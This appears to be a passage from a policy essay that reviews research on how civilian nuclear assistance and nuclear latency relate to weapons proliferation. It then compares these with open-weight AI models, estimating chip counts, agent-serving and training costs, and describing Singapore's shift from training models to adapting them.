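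When the United States put pressure on Taiwan's nuclear programme in 1977, for example, most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on how to respond said they had to accept the American demands. They expected nuclear plants to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States and Canada soon after the 1973 oil crisis had shown the danger of depending on imported oil. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

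Sweden's civilian nuclear programme was supposed to lay the foundation for a bomb but ended up obstructing one. Its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for military purposes would have gone against the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. But the fuel would come from the United States, which would insist on inspections. The United States was keeping the fuel's price low partly to encourage countries to choose these reactors.

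These countries were all allies or friends of the United States, and Miller concedes that this makes them easy cases for his argument. South Korea and Taiwan also feared losing American military protection, and that protection may well have mattered more to them than fuel.

Four countries built nuclear weapons despite having nuclear energy programmes. France built its weapons before the United States adopted a strict nonproliferation policy, and faced no sanctions. South Africa expected the sanctions against it to continue whatever it did about its weapons, because they were also aimed at apartheid. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other priorities. An energy programme gave suppliers a way to apply pressure, but the outcome depended on whether they were willing to use it.

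### Can Miller and Fuhrmann both be right?

Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Miller counted power reactors and excluded research reactors and smaller research programmes, while Fuhrmann counted agreements covering everything from training to reactor supply. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor, so they received help by Fuhrmann's measure but had no energy programme by Miller's. In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann also looked separately at agreements related to nuclear energy and found that countries with these agreements were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

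Miller suggests that the results may differ because political restraints work better on large energy programmes than on smaller forms of cooperation. A country that depends on foreign fuel for a large share of its electricity has a lot to lose if its suppliers leave, but nobody can take back the training that a country's physicists received abroad ten years ago.

If this is correct, the amount of help matters less than whether it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Neither author tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why modest help might carry more risk than supplying a power station.

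Kim (2018) argues in *Curbing Nuclear Latency* that the link between civilian help and weapons holds only for the first half of the nuclear era. In the mid-1970s, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive technology. After that, a state could still get help with a reactor but found it much harder to buy the plants that produce material for a bomb. Fuhrmann's data include the earlier years, when suppliers were least careful, as Canada was in its dealings with India.

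Brown and Kaplow's result does not fit this view well, because most of their data come from after the change. A possible explanation is that IAEA fuel-cycle projects kept spreading relevant skills after exporters restricted the equipment. In any case, an average over the whole period probably overstates the risk of later civilian cooperation.

### Too many explanations for too few cases

All these studies draw on the same small group of weapons programmes. In *Symposium*, an introduction to a debate on the subject, Nexon quotes the political scientist Mark Bell, who complains that researchers have offered "many more distinctive explanations for proliferation than there are cases".

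In 2016, Bell re-tested 31 factors that earlier studies had found significant. He used three methods, each to check for a different way a statistical result can be misleading.

In extreme bounds analysis, researchers run the same test many times with different combinations of controls. A factor passes if its effect stays similar throughout. This guards against results that appear only with certain controls.

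Cross-validation means fitting a model to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. A model can match the past closely by picking up coincidences in particular cases. For example, if several early nuclear powers happened to have large steel industries, steel might look important even if it didn't help predict which country would get nuclear weapons next.

A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree splits the data repeatedly. It might first separate states that have a serious rival from those that don't, then split each group by industrial capacity. This can reveal factors that matter only in combination, which an ordinary model misses unless the researcher includes the combination.

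Most of the 31 factors did not reliably explain which states had sought or built nuclear weapons, and they improved little on the predictions of a very simple model. Bell singled out a few that did better, including sensitive nuclear assistance, some measures of threat, and the pursuit or possession of other weapons of mass destruction. General civilian assistance was not among them. The pursuit or possession of other weapons of mass destruction is probably more a sign of ambition than a cause, since a government that wants chemical weapons may want nuclear ones for the same reasons.

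Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree with most of Bell's criticism but warn against concluding that the failed factors don't matter. A real cause can look weak if researchers measure it badly. For example, studies often measure threat by counting military disputes, but leaders respond to the threats they perceive, and two governments with similar disputes may perceive very different threats.

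They also object that most models estimate one average effect for all countries. Fuhrmann included an interaction between assistance and threat, so this criticism applies less to his work than to most.

Another of their objections applies to every study in this section. The data cover thousands of country-years, but these are not independent observations. India had the same prime minister, neighbours and research reactor in 1960 and 1961. The useful information comes mostly from the 15 to 20 decisions to start a weapons programme, so more years of data on a country that never started one, such as Belgium, add very little.

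### When help gets in the way

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller all assume that foreign help leaves a state technically more able to build a bomb. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, disputes this, arguing that researchers wrongly assume a recipient absorbs everything a supplier provides. Studies of technology transfer in other fields had long shown that a country can receive machines and manuals and still be unable to do much with them.

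Hymans goes further and argues that help can leave a weapons programme worse off. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave (exit), press for change (voice) or carry on out of loyalty. A nuclear weapons programme needs a great deal of loyalty, because talented people must spend years on secret work that much of the world condemns.

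A physicist might spend three years at a foreign laboratory on a civilian exchange, learn the language and publish with colleagues there, and she could probably get a job there. If her government then assigns her to a secret weapons project under an incompetent director, she can leave the country. Her reputation abroad also makes her harder to replace, so she can argue with the director and perhaps win. A colleague who never left home has fewer choices and is more likely to do as he is told. Through thousands of such exchanges, civilian cooperation may cause a weapons programme to lose its best people and make those who stay harder to manage.

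Hymans's main case is Yugoslavia under Tito. Its nuclear programme collapsed despite generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states at a time when controls were minimal. If such help reliably produced bombs, Yugoslavia should have been a strong candidate to build one. Hymans attributes part of the collapse to the scientists' international ties, which made them more likely to leave or resist.

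Later research supports the premise that Yugoslavia wanted a bomb, with Miljkovic concluding in a dissertation that it was trying to make one. But a fading Soviet threat could also explain why it stopped. According to the Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia’s Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s*, Tito pushed the programme towards a weapon after his break with Stalin in 1948, when a Soviet invasion seemed possible. That threat began to fade after the Korean War broke out and, in 1953, Stalin died. The government then worried more about other European countries getting the bomb, particularly West Germany and Italy.

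The two explanations are compatible, because a government under less threat has less reason to pay its scientists well, tolerate their demands or stop them from leaving. But if the fading threat was the main cause, the case is weaker evidence about foreign help than Hymans suggests.

Hymans's argument has some statistical support. Philipp Bleek's models, which Hymans discusses, did not support Kroenig's or Fuhrmann's claims. In some of them, states that received civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that the models had left out some other factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result in *Stop Helping Me* and took it more seriously. One of his reasons was that suppliers often cannot or do not pass on tacit knowledge, skill people learn only by practice, and equipment is of limited use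 without it.

Bleek's suspicion is reasonable. Peaceful states may have accepted more civilian help, which would produce the same negative correlation even if the help had no effect. China, Israel and Pakistan also gained so much from help that it is hard to believe it usually hampers weapons programmes. A safer claim is that the effect of help varies widely, and that it sometimes sets a programme back, depending on how well a government can keep and manage its experts.

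The brain drain argument is more about whether states get nuclear weapons than whether they start programmes. A government might start a programme because it has many foreign-trained scientists, and then lose them. The brain drain also depends on help that brings foreign contacts and career opportunities, since equipment or information alone would not give scientists a new reason to leave.

### Which parts of the finding survive

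The best-supported claim is that help closely tied to building a weapon matters more than general nuclear help. Kroenig found that sensitive assistance made states more likely to acquire a bomb, even among those that already had a weapons programme. Sensitive assistance also held up comparatively well in Bell's tests. Brown and Kaplow found a link between proliferation and fuel-cycle projects, which are closer to a weapon than most civilian aid. In the same analysis, the link for bilateral assistance faded.

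These results overlap because Kroenig and Bell studied many of the same countries. Brown and Kaplow's study is more independent. Its data start after China and Israel had acquired their weapons, so it doesn't rely on two of the three successes behind Kroenig's finding. Brown and Kaplow also studied whether states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas Kroenig studied whether they acquire them. Help with the hard steps may therefore affect both whether governments start and whether they succeed, though the evidence on starting is thinner.

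Fuhrmann's broader claim, that even training and research reactors make states more likely to seek the bomb, is now in doubt but not refuted. No later test has used his measure and shown the effect to be zero. The effect may be small on average, or confined to a few threatened countries in the early decades, and the data are too sparse to tell these possibilities apart.

What a state does with civilian help also depends on its motives and on the politics around it. Threats are a factor in Fuhrmann's results, Bell's short list and the history of Yugoslavia. Outside pressure explains much of what happened in Taiwan and South Korea, and its absence helped France. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of nuclear weapons results largely from dealings between suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the states that try to block sales. When the United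 States and the Soviet Union worked to stop exports, even a buyer with money and ambition could fail to find a seller.

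## Why do some states stop just short of a weapon?

Export controls kept many states from buying enrichment or reprocessing plants, but more than thirty have had one. Only ten have built a bomb. A simple comparison of a bomb's benefits and drawbacks does not explain why many of the others acquired much of what they needed for a bomb and then stopped.

Latency is the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly. Hedging is a policy of keeping that option open without deciding to build one. A state that built its plants only to make reactor fuel can be latent without hedging. A state can also start hedging long before it is latent, as Sweden did in the late 1940s.

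*Never Say Never Again* (Levite) uses hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) adds that intelligence analysts tended to treat suspicious nuclear work as proof that a state had decided to build a bomb, so many supposed bomb-seekers may not have wanted one. Outsiders can see a plant but have to guess at the intention behind it, which can change while the plant stays the same.

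### Counting latent states

Researchers now usually call a state latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, because producing fissile material is the slowest part of building a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) reports that eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and only seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of fifteen years to get a large plant. A state that has such a plant is therefore many years ahead of one starting from nothing.

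*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing facilities from 1939 to 2012. It counts 31 latent states, meaning states that have had this technology, about three times as many as have had the bomb. Later counts are similar, with 32 in *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) and 33 in *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024). These totals include the states that went on to build a bomb, so for each of those, roughly two others had the technology and never built one.

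The dataset also has a low bar for inclusion. It covers laboratories as well as factories, and even counts a small hot-cell facility in Algeria. Fuhrmann therefore calls a state "partially latent" if it produces only small amounts of fissile material in a laboratory, and "fully latent" if it has a plant that could make enough for at least one weapon.

Earlier estimates were much cruder. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces one popular figure to a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, and warned that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying on their good intentions. Greenpeace dropped the condition and said that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months.

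Some academic counts also neglected fissile material. The political scientist Richard Stoll found 48 states capable of building nuclear weapons in 1992, using indicators such as steel production and three years' experience of running a research reactor. He used car manufacturing as a proxy for expertise in explosives and electronics, and assumed that any state could buy uranium. His method excluded North Korea, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

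Sagan argues that such indices really measure self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help, which no state has ever done. Latency is how quickly a state could build a bomb from where it is now, which depends mostly on fissile material.

Counting plants answers that objection but not Sagan's other one, that states with the same equipment may need very different amounts of time to build a weapon. One engineering study estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need about four years to make a weapon, but it assumed American standards of testing and safety. A government willing to accept a crude device could skip much of this work. Internal politics can also slow a programme. In the 1960s, President Nasser gave Egypt's nuclear weapons programme little money, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran it. Sagan concludes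 that any general measure of latency is likely to be a "chimera". This is a bigger problem for predicting what one state could do than for counting how many have the technology.

### What can a state gain from a bomb it hasn't built?

Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence describes three ways in which an unarmed state might use its nuclear technology to hold others back.

In *deterrence by proliferation*, a state threatens to build a bomb if a rival does something it dislikes. In 1974 the Shah of Iran reportedly said that Iran would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt". The American ambassador took this as a warning that Iran would respond if countries such as Israel or Egypt acquired nuclear weapons.

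In *deterrence by delayed attack*, the state goes further and threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. This works only if the war lasts long enough for the state to build one. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state today could assemble a bomb in time to stop an invasion that fast.

In *deterrence by doubt*, a rival holds back because it fears that the bomb already exists. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a weapon by April. The coalition still launched the ground war in February, so although latency worried a general, the case doesn't show that it can prevent an invasion.

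A simple formula shows what makes a threat to build a bomb effective:

weight of the threat = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *K* × *d*ᵀ

Here *q*₁ is the chance that the state builds a bomb if its rival attacks, and *q*₀ is the chance that it builds one if its rival doesn't. *K* is the harm that the bomb would do to the rival's interests, *T* is the number of years it would take to build, and *d* is a number below one that reflects how much less people care about harm in the distant future. The rival holds back if the threat is greater than what it would gain by attacking.

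Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would raise the chance of a bomb from 10% to 60%, that a bomb would do the rival 100 units of harm, and that the rival gives that harm a tenth less weight for each year of delay. The threat of a bomb then weighs 45 units if the bomb is one year away, but only about 17 if it is ten years away. If the rival thinks the chance is 60% whether or not it attacks, the threat has no weight, because holding back would not lower the chance.

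Fuhrmann's three conditions for success fit this formula fairly well. First, the state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, which shortens *T*. Second, the stakes must be high, because otherwise *q*₁ is barely above *q*₀. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody had reason to expect a Japanese bomb in response. Third, the state must show restraint, which keeps *q*₀ low. Restraint matters less for delayed attack, and it weakens deterrence by doubt, because others who are convinced that a state is peaceful will also believe it has no hidden bomb.

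### Why bargaining power may peak in the middle

States have also used latency to extract concessions, mostly from the United States, which has opposed the spread of nuclear weapons even to its allies. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that this works best at a middle level of capability, because the state has to convince Washington both that it might build a bomb and that it will refrain if it gets what it wants. Greater capability makes the threat more believable but also makes it harder for Washington to trust the promise to refrain.

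The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the peak arises.

| State's capability | Chance of a bomb if Washington refuses | Chance if Washington agrees | Reduction Washington gets by agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No way to produce fissile material | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| On the verge of producing it | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Large stockpile, bomb within weeks | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

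*Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe, 2024) describes how President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a small weapons programme in the 1970s to win new security commitments, although the country could not produce fissile material. The United States instead cut off its access to reprocessing technology. North Korea bargained more successfully in the early 1990s, when it could produce plutonium but had not yet made much. It agreed to freeze its programme in a 1994 agreement with the United States. After it had produced large quantities in the 2000s, restraint meant giving up more and became less attractive.

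When Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in 2015, its nuclear programme was further along than North Korea's had been in 1994, and Iran had to give up more. It removed almost two-thirds of its working centrifuges, surrendered most of its enriched uranium and accepted very intrusive inspections. Iranian leaders had also spent years building public support for the programme, which made it harder to cut back.

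The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a handful of negotiations in which much else was at stake. It also seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's prediction that states gain more influence as they get closer to a bomb. Both may be true, depending on what the state wants. If it wants others to leave it alone, it can keep its plants, and greater capability can help it as long as it seems restrained. But a state that wants concessions in return for restraint has to give something up, and the more it has built, the more it must give up to be believed.

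### Do other states leave latent states alone?

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether nuclear latency is a deterrent. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that other states targeted latent states less often in military disputes. But Mehta and Whitlark examined a range of military and bargaining outcomes in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

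Both could be partly right, because coercion includes more than military force. Latency might make a rival less willing to start a fight and the United States more willing to impose sanctions. A study of military disputes would then find a benefit, while a study that also covered other kinds of pressure could find a net disadvantage.

Whitlark and Mehta found that long-running rivalries, alliances and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. States with dangerous rivals get into more disputes anyway, so a study that controls poorly for rivalry will overstate how much latency contributes to disputes.

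Latency may help some states and harm others. Suppose that a typical state has a 10% chance of a crisis each year, and that latency lowers this to 8% for states content to stay unarmed but raises it to 13% for states racing to build a bomb. In a sample with three restrained states for every two that are racing, the average is still 10%. A researcher who didn't separate the two groups would conclude that latency had no effect. With a different mix of states, the same researcher would find that latency was helpful or harmful overall.

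Fuhrmann's later work separates restrained latent states from those racing for a bomb. One test measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. It compared the change after one rival became latent with the change in similar pairs where neither did, which removes any lasting differences between the pairs. When the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' foreign policy preferences became 8 to 12% more similar for at least six years. When it was racing, they became 10 to 32% less similar. Fuhrmann also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, while racing states faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

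This is the best available explanation of the disagreement, but it has weaknesses. UN votes are an indirect measure of influence, and a rival that votes the same way may still be dangerous. The method also can't rule out the effect of other changes that happened just as a state became latent, such as a new government that both built a plant and improved relations with its neighbours. And Fuhrmann acknowledges that the data record what latent states were doing, but deterrence depends on what their rivals believed. Israeli officials, for example, have disagreed among themselves about Iran's intentions.

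### Japan: decades on the threshold

Japan is probably the most advanced latent state. It enriches uranium, and it has extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel at Rokkasho, according to RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026). It belongs to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors monitor its plants.

Japan was using its nuclear industry as a bargaining chip before most of that industry existed. By 1965, American officials thought Japan was unlikely to build a bomb soon, but they worried that it might reconsider if the alliance weakened or China became more threatening. Volpe recounts how Japanese leaders encouraged this worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open. Japan joined the NPT only after the United States had agreed to strengthen its security commitments and return Okinawa. Washington had other reasons to give back Okinawa, including public anger in Japan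 over the American occupation, so it is hard to say how much the hints contributed.

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb vary widely. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at less than a year. But Sagan cites a reported internal Japanese study, written after a North Korean nuclear test, that gave three to five years. That study assumed that the country would build a new type of reactor, expand its reprocessing plant and develop a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile. A crude device would take less time, but it might not be much use against North Korea.

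Fuhrmann thinks Japan's alliance with the United States is a major reason it has stopped short of a weapon, since the alliance already offers nuclear protection and Washington doesn't want Japan to have its own bomb. Some Japanese leaders have also thought that latency gave them some of the benefits of a bomb, and one former defence minister called it a "tacit nuclear deterrent". If they are right, finishing the bomb would add less security than it seems to, while putting the alliance at risk.

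It is unclear whether Japan is hedging. Fuhrmann lists it among the hedgers, but Whitlark and Mehta describe its current aims as purely civilian. Its plants are consistent with both descriptions, and officials' remarks about deterrence may reflect their own opinions more than government policy. No one can tell whether Japan's latency has deterred China or North Korea, because the United States has protected Japan throughout.

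### How many latent states went on to seek weapons?

Of the 32 latent states that Whitlark and Mehta count, ten acquired nuclear weapons. Another 17 had a weapons programme but never got a bomb. The other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a programme.

So 27 of the 32, or 84%, sought weapons at some point. The figure doesn't show whether latency or the weapons programme came first, so it isn't strong evidence that one leads to the other. Many governments built an enrichment or reprocessing plant because they already wanted a bomb, and any state that makes its own fissile material for a bomb becomes latent along the way. Whitlark and Mehta also seem to define a weapons programme loosely, since Kroenig's data include only 18 countries with one. To measure the risk, researchers would need to count how many of the states that became latent without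 a weapons programme later started one, and the totals don't show this.

Sagan suggests two ways latency could make a state more likely to start building a bomb. Supporters of a bomb can argue that it would now be easy, and a pro-bomb government that holds power only briefly might have time to finish one. Fuhrmann thinks latency, on balance, reduces the spread of nuclear weapons because it gives worried governments an alternative to building them. Either effect could be stronger in a particular country.

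Governments that have fully committed to building a bomb rarely turn back, according to Fuhrmann. Most apparent reversals involved states that were hedging and had never made a final decision. Iraq is an exception, but it took a war and intrusive inspections to stop it. Hedging therefore looks like a fairly stable policy, though the classification may partly reflect hindsight, since a state is easier to describe as a hedger once it has stopped.

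### What hedging requires

Hedging can influence other states only if they know about the capability. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium. North Korea showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium before its first test and told them they had seen its deterrent. Other states may not notice the ability alone. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but it had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that other governments worried about one.

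Other states also need a rough idea of how far away the weapon is. For uranium, analysts often use breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The JCPOA aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at one year so that other governments would have time to react. Inspectors can estimate breakout time by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium, but proposals for an AI version of latency have no obvious equivalent. Even for uranium, the figure leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon.

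Finally, hedging requires a threshold that other states can recognise, so that they can tell a state that is waiting from one that is racing to build a weapon. A hedger can stay below it by accepting inspections and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as designing the explosives for a bomb or preparing a test site. In 2019, Whitlark and Mehta thought other states might copy Iran, whose approach had brought it less harm than those of Iraq and Syria, where foreign aircraft had bombed nuclear facilities. But Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3 to 5% that ordinary power reactors use and much closer to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025.

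## Does a downloaded model bring the machines and trained people a programme needs?

Canada's help left India with a reactor and staff who had learned to run it. A downloaded model is a finished product that comes with neither machines nor trained people, and the state must buy or rent chips to run it.

The download could still matter indirectly. A government with a free model has more reason to buy chips, and engineers who modify the model may pick up skills that would later help them train their own.

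### How many chips does one copy need?

While a model runs, the chips have to hold all its weights in memory. That sets a minimum:

chips needed ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory per chip

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released it mostly in a 4-bit format, which uses half a byte per parameter, so the weights come to about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or five of the newer B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each.

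In practice a working copy needs more, because some of the weights stay in a larger format, the model needs memory for the text it is processing, and servers usually hold eight chips each. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of setting up the model, describes two such servers, where the weights fill about 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with more training, so it should need about as much.

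A well-funded university could afford eight or sixteen chips, so cost alone will not stop a determined government from running one copy. Serving many users takes more chips. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more for regular use.

### What would thousands of agents need?

An agent is a model that works through a long task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents can share one copy of the weights, because the chips process their requests in batches. The number of chips needed therefore depends on how many agents work at once and how fast they must work.

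vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a collection of tested configurations, gives some idea of the numbers. One setup served 336 simultaneous clients doing agent-style work on 40 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and another served 240 clients on 40 chips. A setup tuned for speed served only 16 clients on 32 chips.

If these ratios hold at larger scale, 10,000 agents would need about 1,200 chips in the first setup, 1,700 in the second and 20,000 in the third. These figures are rough, since a real agent may use more or less computing power than a benchmark client. A ministry with sixteen chips can test the model and give some of its staff an assistant, but it would need a data centre to have 10,000 agents search foreign software for flaws day and night.

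### Running, adapting and training from scratch

Two 2026 projects show the difference in cost between adapting a model and creating one.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore, a national research programme, took two open models from Nvidia, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages. The main training run used 32 H200 GPUs and took less than five days for the smaller model and less than eight for the larger.

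*K2-Horizon* (2026) comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which trained six models from scratch, also on H200s. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A rule of thumb gives the computation that training requires:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

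The largest model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and large training runs often achieve about 35% of that. On those assumptions, the run took around 1.9 million chip-hours, or 40 days on 2,000 chips.

The table assumes a rental price of $4 per chip-hour throughout, although real prices vary with the chip and the contract.

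| Task | Chips | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 for a year | 16 H200s | 140,000 | $0.6 million |
| Run 10,000 Kimi K3 agents for a year | 1,200 to 1,700 GB300s | 10 to 15 million | $42 to $58 million |
| Adapt the 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model | 32 H200s | 3,700 | $15,000 |
| Adapt the 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model | 32 H200s | 6,000 | $24,000 |
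| Train the largest K2-Horizon model from scratch | H200s, number not known | 1.9 million | $8 million |

The cost figures for adapting and training models leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the final stages of training, which together can cost much more than the main training run. Even so, training K2-Horizon took over 300 times as many chip-hours as adapting the larger Nvidia model.

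Training the strongest models costs far more still. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites Stanford estimates of $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both from 2023. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at about $500 million. The trend is not smooth. According to Grogan, GPT-5 needed less of the initial, most expensive kind of training than GPT-4.5.

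A free model saves a state a lot of money if it would otherwise train an equally good one, but it doesn't reduce the cost of using the model. By these estimates, running 10,000 agents for a year costs at least five times as much as the computing for K2-Horizon's largest model.

### Which states have the chips?

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier AI. They think almost no other country can realistically train models at the leaders' pace, partly because the cost of doing so multiplies by two to three and a half every year.

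But the other 10% is enough to do a lot. The United Arab Emirates has trained K2-Horizon, which ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests when compared with four open models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2. Its main weakness is expert-level science, which is probably the ability that matters most for biological or nuclear work. South Korea is providing 1,000 B200s to the three teams left in its national AI competition, as The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports. By the ratios above, that would be roughly enough to run several thousand agents.

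A state without its own chips can rent them. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *SEA-LION*) trained earlier versions of the Singaporean models on eight rented Amazon servers, in about six days for one model and ten for the other. But the state keeps no machines when the rental ends, and a cloud company can refuse a customer.

Open weights might lead to more infrastructure in one way. A health service in Jordan, for example, can use a closed model without any chips in the country. If it switches to an open model, someone has to supply the chips, and the government may decide to buy them. The government could later take those chips off hospital records and, within hours, give them to a cyber unit. A research reactor is much harder to convert to military use, because a bomb also requires a plant to extract the plutonium.

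This is the closest parallel to the nuclear mechanism, but the effect of any one release is probably small. Governments buy chips for many reasons, and export controls stop some from buying as many as they want. The infrastructure mechanism therefore mostly doesn't apply to model releases. A release makes existing chips more useful, so it helps states that already have many chips far more than states that have few.

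### What do engineers learn by adapting a model?

The case that open models help a state train people is stronger. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that European countries build up "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model quickly if they lose access to foreign ones. They want permanent teams to adapt open models repeatedly so that the knowledge stays in Europe. They cite Singapore's SEA-LION programme as the example to copy.

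Ng and colleagues describe how one such team collected and cleaned web pages in ten Asian languages. To find the best mixture of data, the engineers ran small experiments on 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens of this mixture.

The new training partly erased what the models had learned earlier, including how to follow instructions. The engineers repaired this by training on millions of example questions and answers and by averaging the weights of several versions of the model. The adapted Llama scored 61.8 on a test of Southeast Asian languages, compared with 41.5 for Meta's version.

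Someone training a model from scratch needs most of these skills. By 2026 the team had also built a system in which one model practises tasks while a stronger model scores each word the first model produces. Leading developers finish training their own models in a similar way.

But adapting a model avoids much of the difficulty of training from scratch. The K2-Horizon engineers had to choose the model's shape and use small trial models to work out how fast the large one should learn. They also had to keep a cluster working for months, through hardware faults and sudden jumps in the model's error rate. An automatic monitor checked for such jumps every half hour and could restart the run from an earlier saved copy. The largest model's initial training had 40 rollbacks that were longer than the usual interval. The largest discarded about 140 billion tokens of training, nearly as much as the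 whole 150-billion-token run for the smaller Nvidia model in Singapore.

A team that has only run five-day jobs on 32 chips has had little practice with problems like these. Adapting a model is closer to training one from scratch than running a research reactor is to building a bomb, since the tools and much of the mathematics are the same. But adapting models doesn't by itself show that a team could train a good one.

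A team can learn more from a developer's data, code and records, which most open-weight releases leave out, than from the weights. K2-Horizon's developers released all of these for their six models, including 380 copies of the models saved at different points in training, 21.6 terabytes of data and the logs of 58 training runs. They had copied the dimensions of three of their models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and followed a published DeepSeek design for their two largest. To do this, they needed Alibaba's and DeepSeek's technical reports more than the companies' weights.

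### Singapore went from training its own models to adapting others

Singapore would be a natural place to see adapting models lead to original training, but its programme started with original training. AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* describes one of the first SEA-LION models, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 980 billion tokens. Computer Weekly reports that AI Singapore chose this over fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 because nobody outside Meta knew what data Llama 2 was trained on.

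Later versions started from foreign models, including Llama and Gemma in 2025. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version based on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens (37 times as many as the first SEA-LION), according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). AI Singapore trained it on only 100 billion more. By May 2026 the programme had moved to a newer Qwen model, as AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026) shows, and in September it released the versions based on Nvidia's models.

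The switch made sense for a programme that wanted good regional models at a modest price. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) put the combined budget for SEA-LION and a second national model at S$70 million and said that SEA-LION was not competing with the world's best. The programme also aimed to develop AI talent, and its technical reports suggest that it succeeded. But its engineers became good at adapting models, and there is no sign yet that Singapore plans to return to training large ones from scratch.

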